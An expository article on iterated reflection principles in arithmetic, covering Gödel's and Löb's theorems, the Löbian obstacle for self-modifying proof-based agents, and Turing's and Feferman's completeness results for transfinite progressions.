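# Iterated reflection over the ordinals as a model of trust between successive agents

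## Why an agent cannot prove that its own reasoning is sound

A reflection principle for a theory is an axiom, or a family of axioms, stating that what the theory proves is true. A theory here is a set of axioms that a computer program can list, together with everything that follows from them. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent theory containing a modest amount of arithmetic proves its own consistency, so adding a reflection principle to such a theory makes it strictly stronger. The enlarged theory has its own reflection principle, which one can add in turn. Alan Turing in the 1930s, and later Solomon Feferman, studied the continuation of this process past every finite stage, through the infinite ordinals.

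Since 2013, some AI safety researchers have used the same constructions to model trust between agents. In their models, an agent reasons by proof and can replace itself with a better agent. It must first decide whether to rely on the replacement's reasoning, and the replacement will face the same decision about its own successor. Iterated reflection is one proposal for how this chain of replacements could continue.

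### Agents that act on proofs

The agent model comes from *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013). An agent has a theory T and a goal G, and it takes an action only after proving in T that the action serves G. One possible action is building a successor. The case of interest is a successor that follows the same rule, because agents that each approve a close copy of themselves form a repeating pattern, like tiles on a floor.

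*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a more complex version. One component, a clever but not fully trusted suggester, proposes an action along with a formal proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as that of a fallback action, such as doing nothing. The agent checks the proof and takes the proposed action if the proof is valid, or the fallback if it isn't. However bad the suggester is, the agent does no worse than the fallback, provided that the theorems of T are true. The designers can accept that condition, but a problem arises when the agent also needs it to justify building a second agent of the same design.

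An agent that could predict its smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor, so there would be little point in building it. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Vingean principle in *Vingean Reflection*, a later report whose abstract appears in *New report* (2015), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, where much of this work took place. The parent must therefore approve the successor based on general facts about how it chooses, without knowing in detail what it will do. The survey *Embedded Agency* (2019) classifies this problem as "robust delegation", where the first agent has all the power at the start, since it decides what to build, and the second has all the power afterwards.

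Real AI systems do not choose their actions by searching for formal proofs, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's announcement describes the content of the paper as very far from how a realistic AI would work. The argument for using proof anyway is that risk accumulates. If each self-modification carries an independent chance of disaster, a long enough series will almost certainly end badly. At one chance in a thousand per rewrite, the probability of at least one failure in a thousand rewrites is about 63%. A proof does not add a new risk at every step, because everything that follows from true axioms is also true. Fallenstein and Soares add that logic is a poor tool for describing the physical world but a natural one for describing source code, which an agent inspects when it evaluates a successor.

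A reader of the announcement objected that the model might be one of ten billion equally plausible ones, and asked why it should be more relevant than treating a self-improving AI as a national economy or as a chess program that tunes its own weights. The reply was that a field has to begin with some formal model, if only so that people can state exactly what is wrong with it. That seems fair, but it only justifies using the model to study what trust between reasoners requires. It gives no reason to expect future systems to resemble the model.

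### Provability as a statement about numbers

The usual starting theory is Peano arithmetic, or PA. It has a few axioms for zero, successor, addition and multiplication, together with the principle of induction for every property that the language of arithmetic can express. That language refers only to numbers, so Gödel gave every formula, and every finite sequence of formulas, a code number. A program can then check whether the number p codes a proof of the formula φ in T by going through the proof line by line, and arithmetic can express any such check. Prov_T(φ) abbreviates the arithmetical sentence "some number p codes a proof of φ in T".

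Logicians classify sentences by the pattern of "some" and "every" in front of a mechanical check. A Σ1 sentence states that some number passes the check, as in "a run of 100 nines begins at some position in the decimal expansion of π". A Π1 sentence states that every number passes, as in "no run of 100 nines begins at any position". A Π2 sentence puts "every" before "some", as in "after every position there is a later nine", and a Σ2 sentence puts "some" before "every", as in "from some position on, every digit differs from nine". Each further alternation between "some" and "every" raises the index by one.

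Prov_T(φ) is a Σ1 sentence, and PA proves every true Σ1 sentence. If a number with the required property exists, a search will eventually find it, and PA can verify the check. PA is not guaranteed to prove a true Π1 sentence, since checking the cases one at a time never finishes. Many safety conditions are Π1. Fallenstein and Soares point out that in a computable environment, "up to time ℓ, the AI does not destroy the world" can be checked for each ℓ, but a safety guarantee requires the statement for all ℓ.

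### Consistency, reflection and soundness

Con(T) is the Π1 sentence stating that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in T. It is a weak guarantee, because a consistent theory can still prove false statements. For example, adding to PA the false axiom that PA is inconsistent gives a theory that is consistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. An agent relying on this theory would never contradict itself, but it would wrongly conclude that PA is inconsistent.

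A better guarantee is soundness: all the theorems of T are true of the ordinary natural numbers. Unfortunately no arithmetical sentence expresses it. Alfred Tarski proved that arithmetic contains no formula defining truth for arithmetical sentences, so "every theorem of T is true" has no direct translation. What arithmetic can express is soundness in pieces, and the pieces are the reflection axioms. Local reflection for T has one axiom for each sentence φ:

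Prov_T(φ) → φ

Uniform reflection, written RFN(T), has one axiom for each formula φ(x) with a free place for a number:

for every x, Prov_T(φ(x)) → φ(x)

Consistency is the special case of local reflection in which φ is 0 = 1, because "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to "T does not prove 0 = 1".

Anyone who accepts T has good reason to accept these axioms as well. The lecture notes *Godel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* argue that a person who believes the axioms of T are true, and sees that logic leads from truths only to truths, will agree that if φ follows from T, then φ is true, even with no idea whether φ is true.

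Local and uniform reflection differ when the agent has infinitely many cases to cover. Suppose an agent has proved that, for every n, T proves "there is a nine somewhere after the nth digit of π". Local reflection yields the claim for n = 1, for n = 2 and so on, each from its own axiom, but in general it does not yield the single statement covering every n. Uniform reflection does. For Π1 claims, such as "no run of 100 nines begins after the nth digit", the consistency of T is enough, because if the claim were false for some n, a finite check would show this, T would prove it too, and T would be inconsistent. Similarly, a parent judging a successor does not know which action the successor will choose. One local axiom per action is enough if the list of possible actions is finite, but if the list has no bound and the goal is more complex than a Π1 condition, the parent will in general need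 uniform reflection.

### The theorems of Gödel and Löb

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent theory T with a modest amount of arithmetic does not prove Con(T). In *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, Saitou and Noguchi (2026) used the proof checker Lean to verify a proof that works entirely within arithmetic. Their version covers every consistent theory that has mechanically recognisable axioms and is at least as strong as IΣ1, the fragment of PA that restricts induction to Σ1 formulas.

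Gödel constructed a sentence γ for which T proves that γ holds exactly when T does not prove γ. Suppose T did prove γ. Because T proves every true Σ1 sentence, it would also prove Prov_T(γ), which contradicts γ, so T would be inconsistent. A consistent T therefore does not prove γ. This reasoning is elementary enough to carry out inside T, so T proves "if Con(T), then γ". If T also proved Con(T), it would prove γ and would therefore be inconsistent. Strengthening T does not avoid this, because the theorem also applies to the strengthened theory.

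Martin Löb's theorem extends the result from consistency to every reflection axiom. It states that T proves Prov_T(φ) → φ only when T proves φ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains that although everything PA proves is true, PA proves Prov_PA(φ) → φ only in the trivial case where it already proves φ. The case is trivial because a theory that proves φ also proves every conditional with φ as its conclusion.

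Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's in four steps:

1. Suppose T does not prove φ. Then T + ¬φ, the theory T with "not φ" as an extra axiom, is consistent, since a contradiction derived from "not φ" would amount to a proof of φ.
2. By Gödel's second theorem, T + ¬φ does not prove its own consistency.
3. T + ¬φ proves 0 = 1 exactly when T proves φ, and T proves this equivalence. The consistency of T + ¬φ is therefore the same thing as ¬Prov_T(φ), so T + ¬φ does not prove ¬Prov_T(φ).
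4. It follows that T does not prove ¬φ → ¬Prov_T(φ). That conditional is Prov_T(φ) → φ turned around, so T does not prove the reflection axiom for φ.

Logicians disagree about who first found this derivation. Koskensilta (2012), in *Kreisel, Löb, and G2*, notes that George Boolos and Craig Smoryński credit Saul Kripke, who had it by 1967, while Torkel Franzén credits Georg Kreisel. Löb's own proof took another route. Leon Henkin had asked whether PA proves a sentence equivalent to its own provability, whereas Gödel's γ is equivalent to its own unprovability. Löb showed that PA does prove Henkin's sentence. According to *Godel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, Henkin refereed Löb's paper and noticed that the proof used only one half of the equivalence, which led to the theorem in its present form.

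### The Löbian obstacle

Let Good(a) mean "action a serves the goal G", and suppose the parent and the successor both use T. The parent tries to approve the successor as follows.

1. It reads the successor's source code and proves in T that if the successor does a, then T proves Good(a).
2. To approve the successor, it must prove in T that if the successor does a, then Good(a).
3. The missing link is Prov_T(Good(a)) → Good(a), which is a reflection axiom of T for T itself.
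4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this link only for those actions a for which T proves Good(a) outright.

So the parent can rely on the successor's judgement about an action only if the parent's own theory already proves that the action is good. The parent cannot approve in advance whatever the successor may decide, and this limit is called the Löbian obstacle. The parent can still check the successor's proofs one at a time, but if it has to do that, it has delegated very little.

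One can construct T so that its axioms include its own uniform reflection principle, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem T is then inconsistent. Even if the added axioms were only those of the form "if T proves Good(a), then Good(a)", Löb's theorem implies that T would prove that every action serves the goal, including catastrophic ones. In Fallenstein and Soares's setting, T would prove that no action can do worse than the new fallback, and so that the fallback is the worst policy there is.

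This limit holds even when an agent fully understands its successor. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems in the machine's own system. The assistant reports that it has proved the sentence that would permit the machine to act. The machine knows exactly how the assistant works, but it can conclude only that a proof exists. It still has to get the proof and check it line by line, even though it knows what the result will be. In another of Weaver's cases, the machine has a short proof that a proof exists, but the proof itself is too long for anyone to write down.

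Changing the rule for acting, so that a proof of "T proves A" permits whatever a proof of A permits, solves only part of the problem. Weaver grants that it deals with the assistant and the overlong proof. But the machine might prove "either A, or T proves A" without being able to prove either half, and the amended rule does not cover that case. It also does not cover general statements, since the machine may have proved that, for every n, T proves A(n), and still be unable to prove that A(n) holds for every n.

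Weaver shows that no consistent theory T can always pass from "T proves every instance of A(n)" to "every instance of A(n) holds". Let A(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T". T proves that T proves every instance of A(n), because either n codes no such proof, and a finite check establishes this, or n does code one, and then T is inconsistent and proves everything. If T could always make the step, it would therefore prove its own consistency, contradicting Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

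A more ambitious repair defines an action as acceptable if it is good or if T proves it acceptable, and lets the agent perform any acceptable action. The definition is circular, but a Gödel-style diagonal construction allows it to be stated formally. For every action, T then proves that if T proves the action acceptable, it is acceptable, because this is part of the definition. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves every action acceptable, so the agent is permitted to do anything.

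The difficulty also arises in informal reasoning, as Fallenstein and Soares illustrate with the procrastination paradox. An agent wants someone to press a button and does not care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice a moment later with the same source code. If it assumes that its later self reasons correctly, it can argue that at the next step it will either press the button or have found a good argument that the button will be pressed later still. It concludes that the button will be pressed in either case, so it need not act now. The same argument is available at every step, so the agent never presses the button. An agent using ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, does press the button, because the argument for waiting requires a reflection axiom that ZFC lacks. A proposal that merely removes the obstacle to safe rewrites should therefore arouse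 suspicion, because the same obstacle prevents this mistake.

The problem also arises in logics without arithmetic. Ahrenbach's *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists what Löb's theorem needs: sentences that refer to themselves, an operator that respects logical implication, a rule that every theorem is known, and the principle that whoever knows something knows that they know it. S5, the most popular logic of knowledge, meets all of these conditions except perhaps the first, and it also has the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. If S5 allows self-referential sentences, the agent knows everything, including falsehoods. A defender of S5 can ban such sentences, but Ahrenbach replies that people reason about them without difficulty, so a logic that bans them is not a logic of human-like reasoners.

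The obstacle holds for agents that demand proof, but *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that it does not apply to agents that reason by probability. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on recursive self-improvement, still treats the obstacle as ruling out full certification of a successor, and settles for approximate trust over a bounded horizon.

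### One level lost per generation

Löb's theorem restricts what a theory can prove about itself, but a strong theory can still prove reflection for a weaker one. The simplest way around the restriction, which Fallenstein and Soares take from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, uses this fact. Let T₀ be the base theory, such as PA or ZFC. Let T₁ be T₀ together with RFN(T₀), T₂ be T₁ together with RFN(T₁), and so on, so that each theory after T₀ contains uniform reflection for the one below.

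Suppose the parent reasons in T₁ and the successor in T₀. As before, the parent proves that the successor does a only if T₀ proves Good(a). The missing step, now Prov_T₀(Good(a)) → Good(a), is an axiom of T₁, so the parent can conclude that whatever the successor does is good, without knowing what the successor will do. If T₀ is sound, every reflection axiom for T₀ is true, so adding these axioms keeps T₁ sound. The same reasoning shows that T₂ and every later level are sound.

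Each successor must use a theory one level below its predecessor's. An agent that starts with T₇ can build a successor that uses T₆, which can build one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites, the current agent uses T₀ and can't approve another successor by this argument, though it can still act on what it proves for itself. A designer who expects a thousand rewrites can start with T₁₀₀₀, but has to choose the number in advance, and no number is large enough for open-ended self-improvement.

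Each successor can also prove less mathematics than its parent. T₇ proves Con(T₆), for example, which T₆ does not. Goodstein's theorem is a less self-referential example. It says that the values produced by a simple procedure on whole numbers always reach zero, though they may grow enormously at first. PA proves this for each particular starting number, and even proves that it has a proof for every starting number, but it does not prove the general statement. One application of uniform reflection is enough to prove it. So if PA is the base theory, a parent using T₁ can prove Goodstein's theorem, but the successor it approves cannot. Even if the successor searches faster or runs on better hardware, it will never find justifications for some actions that the parent could have justified.

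An agent at the bottom of the sequence also cannot move back up by adopting the missing axioms. Moving from T₀ to T₁ is a self-modification, and to approve it by this method the agent would have to prove in T₀ that the conclusions of T₁ are true. Since T₁ includes everything in T₀, this would prove reflection for T₀ in T₀, which Löb's theorem rules out. Agents that approve their successors this way have to move down the sequence, whereas mathematicians extend it upwards by adding theories that prove reflection for the ones beneath them.

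But the sequence can continue past the finite levels. T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on combine into a single theory whose axioms a program can still list. Adding that theory's reflection principle gives the next level, and the construction can continue along the infinite ordinals, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers. An agent that started at an infinite level would have infinitely many levels below it, and the question is whether that would allow infinitely many generations after it.

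## How ordinals let one agent approve many successors

An agent that starts at an infinite level can have a chain of successors of any finite length, and its designers don't have to choose the length when they build it. They only need to accept one starting theory. If that theory is sound, so is every theory a later agent uses, and each agent can prove that its successor's conclusions are true without checking them one at a time. This is the best case for iterated reflection as a basis for trust, and it depends on how the infinite ordinals are ordered.

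### Counting past the finite numbers

An ordinal is a position in an ordering. The finite ordinals 0, 1, 2 and so on come first. The first ordinal after all of them is ω, followed by ω+1, ω+2 and so on. The first after all of those is ω·2, and the first after ω·2, ω·3 and every other finite multiple of ω is ω².

The ordinals up to ω² can be pictured as positions in an infinite book. Its pages are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and every page has infinitely many lines, also numbered from 0. Line 5 of page 0 is at position 5. Line 0 of page 1 comes after every line of page 0, so its position is ω, and line 5 of page 2 is at ω·2+5. A bookmark placed after all the pages is at ω². Line 5 of page 2 has a line just before it, but line 0 of page 1 does not, because page 0 has no last line. Logicians call a position like ω a limit ordinal, and a position that directly follows another a successor ordinal.

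A reader who only moves backwards through this book must stop after finitely many moves. From line 5 of page 2, the reader can make at most five moves within that page. The next move can go to any line of page 1 or page 0, even line one million. But every line has only finitely many lines above it on its page and finitely many pages before it. From the bookmark, the first move lands on a line of some page, and the same reasoning applies from there.

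The general proof that no descent through the ordinals is infinite uses their defining property, that any collection of them has a smallest member. Suppose some ordinals did begin an infinite descent, and let α be the smallest that does. The next ordinal in that descent is smaller than α and also begins an infinite descent, which contradicts the choice of α. The positive fractions lack this property, since 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on decrease forever without reaching zero. Ordinals can still increase forever, as 0, 1, 2 and so on do without reaching ω.

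### One theory for each ordinal

The idea of repeating Gödel's extension without end arose naturally when his theorem first appeared, according to Franzén, in *Transfinite Progressions*. Turing's reason for doing it, as Walsh (2021), in *On the Hierarchy of Natural Theories*, describes it, was that anyone who endorses the axioms of T has a principled way to extend them, by adding Con(T), and can then extend the enlarged theory in the same way. Turing worked with consistency statements and local reflection. Feferman also studied the version with uniform reflection, which is the one that suits agents with an unlimited range of actions:

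- T₀ is the starting theory T.
- The theory at α+1 is T_α together with RFN(T_α).
- The theory at a limit ordinal λ contains the axioms of all the earlier theories and nothing else.

So T_ω contains every finite level T₀, T₁, T₂, and so on, and the theory at ω+1 adds uniform reflection for T_ω. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof Theory* also requires that PA can prove the three clauses of this definition. Agents need this too, because a parent must prove how its child's theory is related to its own.

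If T is sound, so is every theory in the progression. Otherwise there would be a first unsound theory. That theory could not be at a successor ordinal, because reflection axioms for a sound theory are true, and it could not be at a limit, because a limit adds no new axioms. This argument takes place outside the progression and can need strong assumptions. With ZFC as the base, Fallenstein and Soares prove that the finite levels are consistent by assuming that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, an infinite size so large that ZFC cannot prove it exists.

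### Why a limit requires a program

Feferman (1962) notes in *Transfinite recursive progressions of axiomatic theories* that logicians usually consider only theories whose axioms a program can list. Without that restriction, one could take every true sentence of arithmetic as an axiom, and the resulting theory would be complete. But an agent that acts on proofs has to recognise axioms, and no program recognises exactly the true sentences of arithmetic.

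This requirement causes difficulty just after the first limit. The finite levels determine which axioms belong to T_ω, but Walsh points out that the definition does not determine the theory at ω+1. The new axioms there have the form "if T_ω proves φ, then φ", and expressing "T_ω proves φ" in arithmetic requires a formula or program that describes the axioms of T_ω. Many programs list the same axioms, but T_ω may be unable to prove that two such programs are equivalent in this way. The reflection principles based on those two programs can then have different consequences.

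Defining the progression past ω therefore requires a program for each limit ordinal. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) gives a simple way to do this. A program whose outputs are all programs of the same kind names the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal its outputs name. A program that ends without printing anything names 0. A program that prints that program names 1, and one that prints the program for 1 names 2. A short loop that prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever names ω, and a program that prints this loop names ω+1. A loop that prints the programs for ω, ω+1, ω+2 and so on names ω·2, and one that prints the programs for ω, ω·2, ω·3 and so on names ω². A loop that prints only the programs for even numbers also names ω, so a single ordinal can have many names.

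Stephen Kleene's older system uses numbers as notations for ordinals. The notation for 0 is 0. If a is a notation for some ordinal, then 2^a is a notation for the next, so the ordinals 1, 2, 3 and 4 have the notations 1, 2, 4 and 16. If program number e lists an endless sequence of notations, each below the next, then 3·5^e is a notation for the first ordinal above them all. The set of correct notations is called Kleene's O. It covers exactly the ordinals for which some computable ordering exists, and no progression that a program can describe goes beyond them.

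Not every number of the form 3·5^e is a correct notation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* gives an example in which program e refers to its own code number and first outputs 2^(3·5^e), so the supposed limit has its own successor among the levels beneath it. The limit theory then includes the theory one step above it, which proves the limit theory's consistency. The limit theory therefore proves its own consistency, and both theories are inconsistent. An agent can't rule out all such cases mechanically, because no program lists exactly the correct notations. Even a correct notation can mislead about where a theory gets its strength.

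### Defining the whole family at once

A progression has infinitely many theories, so nobody can describe them one by one. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's Completeness Theorem*, define them all with a single formula, Ax(a, y), meaning "y is an axiom of the theory at position a". They construct it to hold exactly when a belongs to the ordering and y is either an axiom of T or a reflection axiom for the theory at some position b below a.

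This covers all three clauses of the definition. At position 0, no positions lie below, so the theory contains only the axioms of T. At α+1, the positions below include α, so the theory also contains RFN(T_α). At a limit, every reflection axiom in the theory has already appeared at an earlier level.

The definition is self-referential, because a reflection axiom for the theory at b includes the phrase "the theory at b proves", which must be written using Ax(b, y). Gödel's diagonal construction, which produced the sentence γ, allows a formula to mention its own code number in this way. The self-reference is harmless here because a program can test whether y is an axiom at a without determining what the theory at b proves. The program only looks for a position b below a and compares the text of y with the form that a reflection axiom for b must have. The position b must be below a because,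 if b could equal a, the theory at a would contain its own reflection principle and would be inconsistent.

### Going down and going up

Each agent in a chain of successors uses a lower level than its parent. Suppose a parent uses T_α and its child uses T_β, where β is smaller than α. Then β+1 is at most α, so T_α includes T_{β+1}, which contains RFN(T_β). The parent can then approve the child by the same argument as at the finite levels. The parent must also confirm that the child's notation lies below its own, which a finite computation will show whenever it is true. The parent can skip levels, so an agent at ω+1 could approve a child at 3.

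Turing and Feferman moved up the levels, asking which truths become provable as one adds more reflection. They found that a great many do, given the right notations. Their results don't show that an agent at T_β may adopt T_α, and Löb's theorem still prevents the agent from approving that change by proof. *Proof Theory* describes an extension as a step from a theory one accepts as correct to a larger correct theory. That step relies on accepting the first theory, which is different from having a proof that it is sound.

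The human designers could decide once to accept the theory at some large ordinal, along with the notation for that ordinal, and give that theory to the first agent. Each agent would then approve a successor that uses the theory at a smaller ordinal, relying on proof alone.

### Counting the approvals

An agent at level 3 can start a chain of at most three approvals, a limit the designers set when they chose its level.

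An agent at ω has no level just beneath it. Every smaller ordinal is finite, so the agent must choose a number n, as large as it likes, and build a child at T_n, after which n further approvals are possible. Suppose it instead built a child that would work out its own level later, by a calculation the parent can't predict. The parent could prove that the child would use some finite level, but to trust the child, it would also need to know that, for every n, whatever T_n proves is true. Any proof in T_ω uses finitely many axioms and therefore belongs to some finite level, so this general claim amounts to reflection for T_ω, which T_ω does not include.

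The theory at ω+1 includes the reflection principle for the theory at ω. An agent at ω+1 can therefore approve a child at ω and let the child choose the finite level n of its own successor. In general, an agent at ω+m can put off this choice for m generations.

An agent at ω·2 also has to choose a number, but that number only determines how many approvals can come before the next choice. Suppose it picks 1,000 and builds a child at ω+1,000. After 1,000 more approvals, an agent at ω has to pick a second number. By then it may know far more than the designers did about how often rewriting is useful, and it might pick one billion. The chain then has 1,000,001,002 approvals in all, counting the two at which an agent chose a number. If the first agent is at ω² instead, it chooses how many such choices its successors will make.

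| Starting level | Numbers to choose | Approvals in the longest chain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | none | 3 |
| ω | n, at the first approval | n + 1 |
| ω+1 | n, at the second approval | n + 2 |
| ω·2 | m at the first approval, n once the agents reach ω | m + n + 2 |
| ω² | k at the first approval, then k more numbers, one at each limit reached | k + 1, plus the sum of the k later numbers |

The levels always form a descending sequence of ordinals, so every chain is finite. But if the first level is ω or higher, the chain's length has no finite bound at the start, because an agent could choose a number larger than any proposed maximum.

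Nate Soares described the same freedom in the discussion of *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, a post that tried to replace a finite countdown inside an agent's theory with an ordinal one. He wrote that ordinals can accommodate goals such as getting something done eventually, with some time allowed before the agent must commit to a deadline, and that the chain of agents could be arbitrarily long but never infinite. The post's author later withdrew the ordinal version after finding that its proof subtracted one from an ordinal that might be a limit, and a limit ordinal has no immediate predecessor.

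### What the designer gains

Allowing more rewrites is a weak reason to use infinite ordinals, because a designer who finds the limit of a thousand too low can choose a larger finite number. About 8 × 10^60 Planck times have passed since the Big Bang, and a Planck time is the shortest interval that physicists ordinarily consider meaningful. An agent that started at level 10^61 and rewrote itself once every Planck time since then would still have levels left today, and a short program can list the axioms of its theory.

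The stronger reason to start at ω·2 or above is that the designer can leave the later numbers to agents that will know more when they choose. An infinite level also adds mathematical strength, since T_ω proves everything that the theory at any finite level proves. An agent at ω cannot pass this strength to its child, because the child must be at a finite level. An agent at ω·2 that puts its child at ω+m has m+1 descendants in a row whose theories include all of T_ω.

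Agents along the chain also lose less mathematics than it may first appear. Goodstein's theorem, for example, needs only level 1 when PA is the base, so no agent loses it if the chain stops at that level. Designers who know in advance which results they want to preserve can choose a floor that proves them. But a parent can never pass on its reflection principle for the child's own theory.

Alexander describes another use for an infinite level. A master agent could spend eternity designing sub-agents, each far more intelligent than the last but all less intelligent than the master. In a progression, an agent at ω could build children at levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, and approve each one directly. The improvement would never end, yet no chain of approvals would be longer than the levels allow, because every child comes from the same parent.

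That arrangement needs a master that keeps running without having to approve itself. Alexander's idealised agents only enumerate what they know, so the issue doesn't arise for them. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, however, an agent treats its own future versions as part of the environment, and Fallenstein and Soares regard leaving the code unchanged as conceptually no different from rewriting it. The master would have to approve the version of itself that exists a moment later, and it would drop a level by doing so, just as it would with a complete redesign. An agent at ω would fall to a finite level the first time. Fallenstein and Soares found the version with finite levels unsatisfactory because the rewrites run out, and starting from an infinite ordinal only delays that.

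## What Turing and Feferman proved

Starting the first agent at a higher level allows a longer chain of successors and lets the agent prove more theorems. Turing proved in the 1930s that every true Π1 sentence is provable at some notation for ω+1. In 1962 Feferman proved that, with uniform reflection and the right notation, every true sentence of arithmetic is provable at some level.

For each true sentence it covers, each theorem gives a notation whose theory proves that sentence. The notation depends on the sentence. No single one of these theories proves every true sentence, or even every true Π1 sentence, because its own consistency is a true Π1 sentence that it does not prove.

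### Turing's aim

In his Princeton dissertation, *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1938), Turing tried to avoid the effects of Gödel's theorem as far as possible. Since no mechanical system proves every truth, some steps have to be non-mechanical. Turing hoped to confine these to a single kind of judgement, that a given expression is a notation for an ordinal, and to leave the rest to calculation. This required the progression to be complete, meaning that every true statement of the relevant kind is provable at some notation.

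Turing had Π2 statements in mind. He called a theorem "number theoretic" if it has the form "f(x) = 0 for infinitely many x" for some simple function f, and he showed that every Π2 sentence can take this form. An example is "π contains infinitely many nines". Turing expected his progression to be complete for Π2 statements, but he could prove completeness only for the simpler Π1 sentences.

### A notation built from the sentence

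Turing's example of a Π1 sentence was Fermat's last theorem, which is that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ for any whole number n above 2. The possible choices of x, y, z and n can be arranged in one numbered list, and a choice passes the check if the two sides of the equation differ. The theorem is true if every choice on the list passes.

For any sentence of this form, Turing's method produces a program, number e, that takes a number n and outputs a notation. In Kleene's system, the limit of the program's outputs has the notation 3·5^e. Call this number ℓ, and let u be 2^ℓ, the notation for the next level up. The program follows two rules:

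- If the numbers from 0 to n all pass the check, it outputs the usual notation for n.
- If any of them fails, it outputs u.

The program must refer to its own code number because u depends on e. A theorem of Kleene's, closely related to Gödel's diagonal construction, makes this possible.

If the sentence is true, the program outputs the notations for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever. Then ℓ is a correct notation for ω, and u is a correct notation for ω+1. If the sentence is false, the program eventually outputs u, so the supposed limit has its own successor among the levels beneath it. This is the kind of faulty notation that makes a theory inconsistent, and Turing's proof makes use of it:

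1. Suppose some number fails the check. Then T_ℓ, the theory at ℓ, is inconsistent, because it includes T_u, the theory one level above it, which proves Con(T_ℓ).
2. PA can carry out this reasoning. It therefore proves that if T_ℓ is consistent, every number passes the check.
3. T_u contains PA and proves Con(T_ℓ), so it proves that every number passes the check.

When the sentence is true, T_u is the theory at a correct notation for ω+1, as the theorem requires. *Truth and Turing*, a short account of the dissertation, adds that a simple program can compute the notation from the sentence. The program does not have to determine whether the sentence is true. Emanuele Frittaion points out in *Iterating reflection over intuitionistic arithmetic* that T_u proves the sentence even when it is false, but then u is not a correct notation.

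In Kleene's system, ω+1 is the lowest level at which any true Π1 sentence could be proved by choosing a suitable notation. Each finite ordinal has only one notation, so every notation for ω gives a theory with the same theorems. If that theory is sound, it fails to prove some true Π1 sentence, such as the one stating its own consistency.

### Where local reflection stops

The construction needs only consistency statements. Turing's own progression added something stronger, local reflection for Π2 sentences, and he hoped this would prove the true Π2 sentences as well. Feferman proved that it does not. Even local reflection for every sentence, continued through all of Kleene's O, proves exactly the same sentences as iterated consistency.

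The proof compares the progression with T*, which consists of the base theory together with every true Π1 sentence as an axiom. No program can list these axioms, so no agent could use T*, but it sets an upper limit on what local reflection can yield. Suppose T* already proves everything that the theory at some level b proves. The next level adds axioms of the form "if T_b proves φ, then φ", and there are two cases:

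- If T_b proves φ, then T* proves φ too, and so it proves the axiom.
- If T_b does not prove φ, then "T_b does not prove φ" is a true Π1 sentence, which makes it an axiom of T*. The reflection axiom follows because its condition is never met.

T* therefore proves every axiom added at the next level. Limit levels add no new axioms, so T* proves everything in the whole progression.

But T* misses some true Π2 sentences. A sentence is a theorem of T* if some proof derives it from the base theory and Π1 sentences that are all true. Those Π1 sentences are true exactly when every number passes certain checks, so provability in T* is a Σ2 property, with "some" before "every". Gödel's diagonal construction then gives a Π2 sentence δ that is true exactly when T* does not prove δ. If the base theory is sound, T* proves only true sentences, so it cannot prove δ, because δ would then be false. Therefore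 δ is true but not provable in T*.

This limit matters more for some goals than others. "The AI never destroys the world" is Π1 in a computable environment, so if it is true, iterated consistency proves it at some ordinal notation. "Every request eventually gets an answer" is Π2, and some true guarantees of this form cannot be proved at any level of iterated local reflection.

The argument does not extend to uniform reflection. For each particular number n, T* can still prove "if T_b proves φ(n), then φ(n)" by whichever of the two cases applies. But a uniform reflection axiom makes this claim for every n at once, and T* may have no way to combine its infinitely many separate proofs into one.

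### Feferman's theorem

Feferman's completeness theorem states that if the base theory is PA and each step adds uniform reflection, every true sentence of arithmetic is provable at some correct notation in Kleene's O. His proof always gives a notation for an ordinal below ω^(ω^(ω+1)).

This ordinal is much larger than those in the earlier examples. If ω² is the length of an infinite book, ω³ is the length of a shelf holding an endless row of such books, and ω⁴ that of an endless row of such shelves. The ordinal ω^ω comes after every finite power of ω. Feferman's bound is larger still, because its exponent is an infinite power of ω.

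His proof relies on the ω-rule, which allows a reasoner to infer "A(n) holds for every n" from separate proofs of A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on. No finite reasoner can write out infinitely many proofs, so the recursive ω-rule allows the inference exactly when a program can generate all of them. PA with the recursive ω-rule proves every true sentence of arithmetic. Logicians usually credit this result to Joseph Shoenfield, who published it in 1959, but Pakhomov and colleagues point out that Kurt Schütte had proved it in 1956.

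According to *Reducing ω-model reflection to iterated syntactic reflection* (2021), Feferman showed that uniform reflection along a carefully chosen notation can simulate each use of the rule. Suppose the theory at some level proves A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on. If the next theory can prove that the lower one proves every instance, uniform reflection gives the general claim. The difficulty is meeting that condition, and Frittaion explains that a straightforward induction on the infinite proof doesn't guarantee it. Feferman solved the problem with programs that refer to their own code numbers in increasingly complicated ways. Pakhomov and colleagues suggest that this difficulty is why few logicians know the proof.

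### Turning a sentence into an ordering

Pakhomov and colleagues give a much shorter proof. They replace Kleene's notations with any ordering that a program can compute and that PA proves is linear, meaning that of any two different positions, one comes first. PA need not prove that the ordering is well-founded. They first construct an ordering that is well-founded exactly when the sentence is true, then show that induction along that ordering proves the sentence, and finally obtain the induction from iterated reflection.

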